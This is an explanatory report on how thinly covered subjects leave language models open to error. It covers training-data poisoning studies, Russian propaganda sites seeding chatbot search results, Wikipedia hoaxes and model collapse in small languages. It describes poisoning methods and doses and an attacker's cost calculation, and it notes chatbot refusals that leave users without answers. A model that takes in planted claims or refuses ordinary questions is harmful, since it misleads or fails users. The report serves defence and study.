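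In the other experiment, *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models further training on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 planted ones, which taught the models to slip a certain word or name into their poems and stories. Common terms were easier to elicit than rarer ones, but the comparison used only four. "Birds" and "1997" each appear more than 100 million times in a large collection of web text, while "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson" each appear 6 or 7 million times. A year may be easier to fit into a poem than a singer's name for reasons unrelated to frequency, and Sun and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

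*PoisonForge* also provides little evidence about false facts, because a poem that mentions Guatemala doesn't contradict any facts. Its results depended heavily on the training method. The planted word appeared in 43.1% of outputs when the researchers trained a small add-on to each model, but in only 4.7% when they adjusted the whole model.

Studies of implanted facts are more relevant here. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true, testing 24 claims one at a time. These included plausible claims (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league) and absurd ones (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). The model usually began to answer as if a claim were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, with absurd claims needing more. That is 8 to 40 times the number Souly and colleagues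 needed for a backdoor, although the training methods were too different for an exact comparison.

The model kept to most of the plausible falsehoods it had learned, even when Slocum and colleagues told it that its training had included something false, or when a second model argued against the falsehoods over several turns. It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Training may therefore give a careful local historian's text no more weight than a careless marketing contractor's.

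The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false claim beforehand. A claim about a hot spring in a Tasmanian forest would score well on that measure. Slocum and colleagues included a group of claims about events too recent for the model's original training text to contradict, but many of those were already plausible to the model before training on the planted documents. The experiment varied plausibility, not the amount of true text, so it can't show how much the lack of contradiction contributed.

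Researchers could use invented villages to test directly whether thin coverage makes a domain easier to corrupt. They could write 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 true documents about each village, add a fixed number of false documents about every village, and mix them all into ordinary pretraining text. If the trained model gave false answers much less often about villages with more true documents, that would be good evidence that thin coverage does make a domain easier to corrupt.

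One careless article is far less false text than any amount that had an effect in these experiments. A model could be trained on the tour company's page and never repeat it. The article would be most likely to influence a model through training if other websites copied it.

### Damage that a quick test misses

Ordinary tests can miss damage to a model even in a domain that brings in a lot of money. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues, false medical text made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot adds that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical tests, and that instruction tuning did not repair them. This is a reason not to rely too much on the weak effects that Graf and colleagues measured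 after instruction tuning.

The study covered only medicine, so it can't show whether poisoning would have done more harm in a neglected domain. It does suggest that a developer could pay for tests in a domain and still miss the poisoning.

Asking about the false claim directly is better, but it can still mislead. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. They then had a program play a game in which it had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities.

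When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements did. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because the muddled answers often led to a third city. With half as many false statements, the reverse happened in two small models, which still favoured the true capital for some countries when asked directly but led the program to the false one more often than before.

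Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, and had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false stories.

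Corrections can also be incomplete. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements about capitals in a model's training data with false ones, then trained the model on the true ones. The model again favoured the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but in the game it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random. A model given the same correction without the earlier false statements was right 88.4% of the time.

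The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, and that model was right 82.7% of the time after correction. Well-documented subjects on the web probably resemble this second case, because the true pages stay online when false ones are added. A village with no true pages on some point may be closer to the case where false statements replaced true ones. These results come from three runs of one small model, and some other models lost accuracy after correction even without any poisoning, so they only suggest that fixing an answer may not fix everything that depends on it.

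### Who would gain from corrupting a domain

Deliberate poisoning takes effort, so someone has to expect a benefit from it. If g is what the changed answers would be worth to an attacker, π the chance of success and c the cost, then an attack is worthwhile only when

π × g > c.

False text is cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues paid between $16 and $80, depending on the AI model, for 40,000 documents about one false claim. Anthropic considers getting text into the training data to be the main obstacle. It is also hard to imagine who would try to post comments on 190,000 pages to promote an imaginary spring at Weldborough, since a rival hotel might gain only a few bookings before visitors discovered that the spring didn't exist.

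Many neglected domains are probably safe from deliberate corruption for this reason. The exceptions are domains that matter far more to an outsider than to the developer. In the earlier example, the $2 million domain was not worth a specialist's salary to the developer. If a political group valued different answers there at $1 million and had a 20% chance of success, it could spend up to $200,000 on the attempt, and nobody at the developer would be watching. Elections in small languages are a good example, and the pro-Russian Pravda network already publishes in many of these languages.

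An attacker may not have AI in mind. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that troll farms, groups paid to post misleading material, already reach millions of people a month. Models might take in even more of this material than people do, because only people get bored with repetitive or obviously invented posts. Influencing human readers is reason enough to fund a campaign, so any effect on a model comes at no extra cost. A domain can therefore be worth protecting even if no one would try to poison a model on that subject.

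This argument is based on incentives and needs evidence about which subjects attackers choose. If most planted text turned out to concern large brands and national elections, careless articles would be a bigger threat to neglected domains than propaganda.

### Defences that need no subject experts

Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This helps only if the developer does inspect them, and the best inspections often depend on expert knowledge. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established facts and how they relate. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Medicine has such databases because hospitals, drug companies and governments have paid for decades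 of careful record-keeping, but there is nothing comparable for the history of one village.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on false claims labelled as false and paired with corrections. These would make up 5 to 10% of the tokens in a later stage of training. Someone has to check the claims first, so the choice of claims would probably follow the interests of fact-checkers and their funders. The method is also meant to teach general patterns of misleading language, which could help in other domains, but it might do little against a travel article that reads normally and describes a place that doesn't exist.

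Graf and colleagues suggest several defences that don't require anyone to know the subject. A developer could separate comments from the main text of each page, then remove them or filter them more strictly. One program could do this for every domain and most languages, so the cost would not depend on a domain's revenue, and the protection would count as spillover in the spending formula.

The main drawback of removing comments would be the loss of good text. Only about 3.4% of pages have comments, so the total loss would be small, but some subjects would lose more than others. Comments on a local history blog may include memories or corrections that appear nowhere else. If Probert had written "there are no hot springs here" below the tour company's article, a program that removed comments would have kept the mistake and deleted the correction. Stricter filtering would be safer than removal,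 but the filter would still have to distinguish a hotel owner's correction from something a stranger made up.

Developers could also check provenance, meaning where a text came from and who could add to it. They might give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This is easy to automate, but it would penalise small websites run by volunteers more than newspapers that require readers to log in. In a neglected domain, the volunteers' pages may be most of the available text.

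Comparing successive crawls of the same page would be more selective. If a comment appears long after the page was published, a program can flag the comment and leave the original text alone. Common Crawl already publishes regular snapshots, so developers wouldn't need to collect all the copies themselves. But they would have to match and compare billions of pages, and genuine corrections also tend to appear late.

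Some developers have AI rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this as a defense, rewriting removed gibberish and similar attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, since a faithful rewrite keeps a page's mistakes.

Defences aimed at comments would not stop false text that a site's owner publishes, such as the tour company's article or stories on a propagandist's own news site. To stop those, a developer would have to judge the reliability of the whole site, and a new site about an obscure subject may have no record to go by.

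Websites could prevent some poisoning before crawlers copy their pages by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or using software that flags repetitive comments. A few platforms, such as WordPress, run a large share of the sites that take comments, so a change to their default settings could protect many small sites. Otherwise, each site's owner would pay for the extra moderation, while much of the benefit would go to AI developers.

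## How chatbots that search the web answer when reliable pages are scarce

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page published yesterday, even if its model finished training months ago. Anyone with a website can try to change its answers this way. One false page can determine the answer on a subject that nobody else has written about, whereas on a well-documented subject there are also many accurate pages for the chatbot to find.

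### From question to answer

Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot how to get to the Weldborough hot springs. The chatbot turns the question into a search query, such as "Weldborough hot springs directions", and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The chatbot then opens some of the highest-ranked pages and summarizes them, often with links.

The tourist's mistake affects every step of the search. A query with the words "hot springs" favours pages that mention them, so the tour company's article, while it was online, would have matched better than a hotel page about a cold river. Search engines also consider how other people have interacted with a page, but hardly anyone makes this query, so they have little of this data to go on. The chatbot could read further down the list than most people do, but it probably wouldn't find a page saying that Weldborough has no hot springs, because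 nobody had a reason to write one.

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model usually had to be trained on thousands of documents before it began to answer as if a false claim were true. With retrieval, the same model could repeat a claim after reading one page, because it would only be summarising that page. The damage from retrieval is also easier to undo. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that a developer can block a site from the chatbot's searches, but can't do the same for text the model has already learned in training.

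The term "data void" comes from *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), which used it for search terms on which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google both displayed result counts in the tens of thousands, but the first page came mostly from weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd thought someone with a new website and a little knowledge of search rankings could reach the first page fairly easily.

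In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested chatbots by publishing a made-up ranking on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first. Within a day, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it, but Claude was not.

AI search summaries can give bad advice even when nobody intends to deceive. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended eating a small rock every day, accurately repeating the advice in a satirical article. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that hardly anyone had asked about this before, and that the article, which a geology software company had republished, was one of the few pages on the question.

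### Two tests of the Pravda network

Researchers have studied data voids in chatbots mainly through the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the network's English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was publishing for AI systems rather than for people, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

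NewsGuard chose 15 false stories from the network and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the story were true, and with the aim of producing misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the 450 answers, rebutted it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less of a problem. On 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

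| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and manipulative | Neutral |
| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). In an informal test that UTS (2025) published, ChatGPT and Copilot both called the story false.

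Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, cite an unpublished NewsGuard figure that neutral or leading questions led to a wrong answer in about 16% of cases. If that means 16% of the 300 neutral and leading questions, the manipulative questions produced about two-thirds of all the false answers, and NewsGuard's rate for ordinary users would be about 16%. If it means 16% of all 450 questions, the manipulative ones produced about half, and the rate for ordinary users would be about 24%. Both rates are well above 5%.

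The rest of the gap could come from how the researchers classified answers. If a chatbot relays a story but advises caution, NewsGuard counts the answer as repeating misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues may not count it as confirming the story. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the later study left out, and it doesn't publish their individual scores.

Timing may have mattered too. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own report, which had been in the news for weeks. By late April, a chatbot that searched for one of those stories could find articles explaining that the story was false.

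So both figures can be right. NewsGuard's better reflects how chatbots respond when people already assume a false story is true or try to get a chatbot to write one, while the 5% better reflects how they respond when people simply ask whether the story is true. The shares of answers with Pravda links are much closer, at 12% and 8%, which suggests that the chatbots found the network's pages about equally often in both tests.

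### Scarcity or manipulation

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because nothing better is available, not because Russia has successfully groomed them. None of the 96 answers to their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to the network. All 34 links to it appeared in answers to five narrow questions, including one about NATO facilities in Odesa and two about biological laboratories in Armenia. For three of those five questions, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers.

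This is good evidence about links but weaker evidence about false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. It may have found the claims on other sites or made a plausible guess. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing less likely because different chatbots made mistakes on the same questions, but they could not rule it out.

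The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Searches for the name had previously led to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes several chatbots then repeating the story as fact. But the Pravda network mostly translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western media cover extensively, and chatbots cite it mainly where that coverage is missing.

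The links that chatbots cited in early 2025 almost certainly came from web searches rather than from training. DFRLab found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, and one article a chatbot cited to NewsGuard was dated 20 February 2025, a few weeks at most before the report came out.

By November 2025, the number in Common Crawl had risen to about 40,000. That is a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, but it could matter on subjects that few other pages cover. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned the articles, because the most suitable open model, one of Meta's Llama models, had training data only up to December 2023. When tested on older propaganda, the model completed almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from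 another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

### Average questions and questions in a void

Later tests disagree almost as much as the first two, and the choice of questions again explains much of the disagreement. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used a program to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the Kremlin's version, and the rate was even lower for the ordinary news questions.

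GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by contrast, asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of their answers, though many of those answers included a warning or named the source. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%.

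If v is the share of questions that fall into a void, and e is the rate of false answers inside or outside one, then

overall rate = v × e(void) + (1 − v) × e(covered).

If a chatbot were wrong 30% of the time in voids and 2% of the time elsewhere (both rates are invented), its error rate would be 4.8% on a test with a tenth of its questions in voids and 30% on a test made up entirely of them. The same chatbot could therefore produce both kinds of headline. The low average is more reassuring for someone who follows the war in general than for someone who asks about one village near the front.

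A leading question can also create a void within a well-covered subject, because the pages that share its assumption are fewer and worse. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributable to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion.

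That test measured citations rather than falsehoods, and citing a Russian ministry for Russia's position can be reasonable. Only two links in all the answers led to the Pravda network, which suggests that it was a small part of the problem. Chatbots more often cited established outlets such as RT, sometimes through copies on other sites. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted in English.

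A study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), found results between the extremes. It examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly rebutted them.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. People who switch from chatbots to ordinary search may therefore see more propaganda, though they can easily tell when all the links lead to unfamiliar sites.

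### What makes a void

Low revenue alone doesn't explain data voids, because they also occur on subjects that attract large audiences, such as breaking news. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017, and then a great many people did at once. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people on Twitter and Reddit rushed to connect the gunman with the left-wing Antifa movement and influenced the first page of search results within hours. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short and showed only the claim.

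Journalists tend to fill voids of this kind quickly because they have an audience for the correction. Walter and Muros note that chatbots fail more often on new false stories and do better once fact-checks appear. News coverage can also fill an old void. The reports about the Weldborough mistake are now probably the best pages on whether the village has hot springs.

Few people write about Harrold-Oklaunion or look it up, so a false page about the town could remain unchallenged for years. But the page would also reach almost nobody unless the attacker first persuaded people to search for the town. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who fill the search results for an unusual phrase with their own pages, then spread the phrase through talk radio or Wikipedia so that people look it up.

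Revenue also affects how well chatbots answer, mainly the revenue of the people who write web pages. A chatbot's chance of finding a good account of a village council meeting depends on whether a local newspaper could afford to send a reporter. The AI developer's revenue matters later, when the developer decides whether to license an archive or pay someone to supply the missing information.

The evidence from different languages is mixed. Sadeghi cites tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. These languages all have relatively few speakers, but the Nordic countries are rich. NewsGuard tested seven languages and found worse results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, which together have well over a billion speakers. Greene and Shapiro mention a test on voting in the 2026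 American elections in which every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. The number of trustworthy pages on a question seems to matter more than the size or wealth of the market, but none of these tests measured revenue.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by taking several thousand questions and counting the reliable pages that a search finds for each. They could compare that count with how often people search for the topic, how old it is, and how much advertisers pay to appear beside it. If advertising prices still predicted the number of reliable pages among topics of similar age and popularity, that would support the commercial explanation. Repeating the searches a month later would show which voids had closed, which is useful because low revenue may greatly prolong voids even if it has little effect on whether they open.

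### Blocking, labels and refusals

Blocking propaganda sites is the simplest remedy, and some developers appear to have tried it. According to Sadeghi, by May 2025 some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods and linked to other propaganda sources. NewsGuard sells developers a product for tracking such claims and sites, so it has an interest in showing that they need outside help. But a small experiment by GDI had a similar result. Blocking 191 sites cut the number of Claude's searches that returned one of them from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although 34 answers are too few to detect a modest effect.

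Blocking is also hard to keep up because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and other sites repost its articles. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that researchers had found Gemini and other chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions, whereas Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains at all. The studies may have used different lists of sites or tested different versions of Gemini. Someone also has to compile the list of sites to block. Governments, charities and companies such as NewsGuard do this for Russian propaganda, but nobody does it for tour companies whose marketing contractors are careless.

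Labels preserve more information. A reader who asks whether Russia has captured a particular village benefits from knowing that Russia says so and that nobody else has confirmed it. When GDI asked about a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent verification. A chatbot asked about Weldborough could similarly say that its only source was a tour company's blog.

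Chatbots don't do this reliably. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim. Only one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation. Another nine connected the claim with disinformation outlets or campaigns, ten called it unverified, and ten said reports conflicted, which treats a fabricated claim much like a real dispute.

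A refusal avoids a false answer but leaves the person without any answer. Gemini was the only chatbot in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test that sometimes declined biased or manipulative questions as unsafe, and it cited the fewest Russian state sources. This supports refusals only modestly, because Gemini gave the most false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Its refusals also depended on sensitive subjects or wording, not on a lack of good pages, so a question about bathing in Tasmania would not trigger them.

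Google's changes after the rock-eating episode came closer to addressing voids directly. Reid said the company had built better ways to detect nonsensical questions that should not get an AI Overview, and had limited the use of satire and user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. Detecting nonsensical questions can help in every subject, but it is easier to recognise that a question about eating rocks is silly than that a question about hot springs rests on a mistake. Other companies have described their efforts more generally. In response to the Demos study, OpenAI said it filtered harmful content and worked to detect covert influence campaigns, and Mistral said it was constantly improving its detection.

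Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages can't fix a void, because new bad pages can replace them unless someone publishes something better. Their example is a phrase about crime that hardly anyone but white supremacists used online. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that searching for it had radicalised him. News coverage of the phrase then gave search engines better pages to return, but white nationalists switched to a slightly different wording.

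Filling a void can take little work, since one accurate page is as likely to determine the answer as one false page. Probert could add a sentence to the hotel's website saying that Weldborough has no hot springs, and a chatbot that searched for them would probably find it. But she had no reason to write that sentence until people started calling.

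## Why errors last in sources that few people maintain

A false sentence stays on the web until someone notices it and bothers to remove it. Tourists who turned up at Weldborough exposed the tour company's mistake, and the company deleted its article. A wrong opening date for the village hotel would inconvenience hardly anyone, so it could stay online for decades.

### Entry and correction

Suppose e errors enter a source each month, and editors correct each existing error with probability c. If the source has N errors now, next month it will have

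(1 − c)N + e.

The number of errors in a source, N, stops changing when corrections match new errors. This happens at N = e/c, where e is the number of new errors a month and c is the share of existing errors that editors correct each month. If two encyclopaedias gain errors at the same rate, but editors correct 50% of errors a month in one and 2% in the other, the first settles at 2e errors and the second at 50e. An average error lasts two months in the first and just over four years in the second.

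The neglected encyclopaedia also takes much longer to reach its final level. If both start with no errors, they develop like this:

| Time since the start | Errors at 50% correction | Errors at 2% correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1e | 1e |
| 1 year | 2e | 11e |
| 5 years | 2e | 35e |
| Eventually | 2e | 50e |

Someone who compared the two sources after a month would judge them equally reliable. In practice, the neglected source probably also receives fewer new errors, because fewer people write for it. But even with a tenth as many new errors, it would end up with 5e errors, two and a half times as many as the busy source, and probably in much less text.

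Money affects the result only if it changes e or c. Enthusiasts can keep c high on a subject that earns nobody anything.

### How long hoaxes survive

Wikipedia is a good place to test this because it keeps a record of its edits. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles about invented subjects, all of which editors of the English edition had eventually flagged and deleted. Trusted volunteers check, or "patrol", 80% of new articles within an hour.

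Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 96% within a month, while about 1% lasted more than a year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. One that outlasted its first day had a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. This implies that editors removed about half of these hoaxes in the first month but only about 9% of the remainder each month after that. If they had kept removing half every month, only about one in 4,000 would have lasted that year.

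So c isn't constant, even within one encyclopaedia. Every new article gets one deliberate check. A hoax that passes it stays up until a reader happens to recognise it, which can take years if the subject is obscure.

The hoaxes that survived tended to look like proper articles. Kumar and colleagues compared failed hoaxes with 301 successful ones, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. The failed ones were almost entirely plain text, without the links, footnotes and information boxes of a normal article. In a separate experiment, people who saw a hoax beside a genuine article and couldn't search the web identified the hoax 66% of the time. A program that also considered the author's editing history and earlier mentions of the subject was right 86% of the time.

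Judging articles by their appearance can also hurt honest newcomers. The genuine articles that editors wrongly flagged had even less formatting than the successful hoaxes. A retired miner who wrote a history of Weldborough without footnotes might look more suspicious than someone who formatted a hoax carefully.

Wikipedia hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and 24 hoaxes drew more than 10,000 views each. An invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens got into at least one non-fiction book before anyone exposed the hoax in 2015, and deleting the Wikipedia article did not correct the book.

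These figures probably understate how long errors last. They leave out hoaxes that nobody has caught and false sentences in genuine articles, which Wikipedia has no way to tag. An imaginary hot spring would most likely appear as one sentence in a real article about the village.

### Small editions of Wikipedia

In August 2020, a Reddit user drew attention to an American teenager who didn't speak Scots but had written nearly 23,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia since around 2008. Many were in English written with a sort of Scottish accent. According to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), some Scots speakers had been saying for years that something was wrong.

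Correction therefore requires both noticing an error and fixing it, and here fixing was harder. Fixing thousands of articles was presumably too much work for the few people who cared, until the press reported the story. Editors then deleted most of the teenager's articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. Anyone who had downloaded it for training before the deletions still had the old text.

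The Greenlandic Wikipedia never had enough editors to fix its errors. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them contributed to the edition over two decades. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) explains why Wikimedia's language committee agreed that September to close it. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied the language academically, was left to find and delete it.

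Translation tools had let anyone add pages of bad Greenlandic in minutes, but removing them still depended on one person. The committee feared that the edition would harm the language. Closing it stops new errors, but developers who reuse crawls from before the closure may still train on its pages.

Larger communities can defend themselves against the same tools. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that Wikipedia editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented material in the translations.

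Other Wikipedia editions also have quality problems, though Scots and Greenlandic could be unusually bad cases. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) checked every edition except the English one with filters that developers normally use on raw web text. The filters removed passages in the wrong script and articles that duplicated or nearly duplicated others, and 29% of articles failed. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles to exact duplicates, many of which consisted of one word meaning "Reference".

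But quality was only weakly related to how much data a language had. Of the Wikipedia editions in the least-resourced languages, 113 reached the highest of four quality tiers, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. The Swedish edition was in the third tier, although Sweden is a rich country, and bots had written about two-thirds of its articles, according to an earlier estimate. This is fairly good evidence that volunteers can keep a source tidy when there is little money in it, but weaker evidence that its content is true, since a false date or a page of original nonsense in the right alphabet would pass the quality filters.

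Removing bad text can also make a model worse when there is little text to train on. The filters cut more than half of the roughly 13,000 articles in Acehnese, an Indonesian language. A small model trained from scratch on what remained scored 12 points lower at sorting texts by topic than one trained on everything. However, a model already trained on many languages scored 8 points higher when adapted with the filtered text than with the full set.

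### The loop from one model to the next

Greenlandic speakers have reason to worry not only about one bad encyclopaedia, because errors can spread from one model to the next without anyone intending harm. A model trained on little Greenlandic writes it badly, someone publishes the text, a crawler collects it, and the next model learns from it.

Machine translation was filling the web in small languages before chatbots were common. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) describes a collection of 6.38 billion sentences that exist online in more than one language. Sentences in the ten best-resourced languages appeared in four languages on average, while those in the ten least-resourced appeared in 8.6. Few people would pay to have a sentence translated into eight languages by hand, so software probably produced most of these translations.

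Repeatedly training models on one another's output can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety that affects rare content first. Suppose each model trains only on text from the previous one, in the same amount as the original human text, and reproduces the frequency of every fact exactly, apart from random variation. A fact expected to appear once in the new text then has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and if it disappears, no later model can recover it.

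| Mentions in the human text | Chance of loss after one generation | Chance of loss after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 100 | Practically none | Practically none |

Real models sample less fairly than this. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common text-generation methods favour likely sequences, so even a model with perfect knowledge would overproduce common patterns. If that bias removed a fifth of a fact's mentions in each generation, 100 mentions would fall to about 33 after five generations.

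Words and grammar can disappear in the same way. Yiddish is a Germanic language, but many of its everyday words come from Hebrew and Aramaic. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that these words made up 10.2% of the text on web pages by genuine Yiddish writers and 3.6% on machine-translated pages. In the same study, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, translated English sentences into Yiddish. Excluding grammatical words, Hebrew and Aramaic words made up 1.6% of the vocabulary in its translations, compared with 6.2% in the human versions. Llama often used a Germanic word instead, which made the text understandable but less like real Yiddish.

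The loop would produce this pattern, but the pattern might have other causes. A model trained on very little Yiddish of any kind could fall back on German, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly what Llama was trained on.

Ordinary tests are bad at detecting the loss. Katz and colleagues found that a standard translation score was only weakly related to whether a model used the Hebrew-derived words. Machine text can also end up in the tests. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the human translations in a test based on Wikipedia sentences with GPT-4o-mini's. Most translation systems then scored higher, and the ranking of systems could reverse. A developer who relied on such a test might think its model was improving in a small language when the model was only becoming more like other models.

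The main reply to fears of collapse is that developers keep the human text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that variety must disappear if synthetic text replaces all the real text in every generation. But *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if the synthetic text is added to the real text. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) lists several later studies that agree, and others in which fresh human data kept training stable. Reusing old crawls therefore has a benefit, because it preserves text from before chatbots.

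Small languages may still be at risk, though, because human text can remain in the mix while its share shrinks. In mC4, a public collection of web text in 101 languages, only 42% of the pages labelled Yiddish came from known Yiddish sources. At least 30% were machine-translated, and 22% were Hebrew that a program had mistaken for Yiddish. Katz and colleagues had to check hundreds of websites and sample pages by hand to find this out.

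A developer could pay for the same work in any language. Some commercial models write Maltese well, which suggests that developers can escape the loop, at least in an official EU language.

### Visitors and volunteers

AI could also lower c by drawing people away from the sites that volunteers maintain. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year. According to Pew Research Center, the foundation blames generative AI and AI search summaries, and bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. Those bots can copy errors but don't usually correct them.

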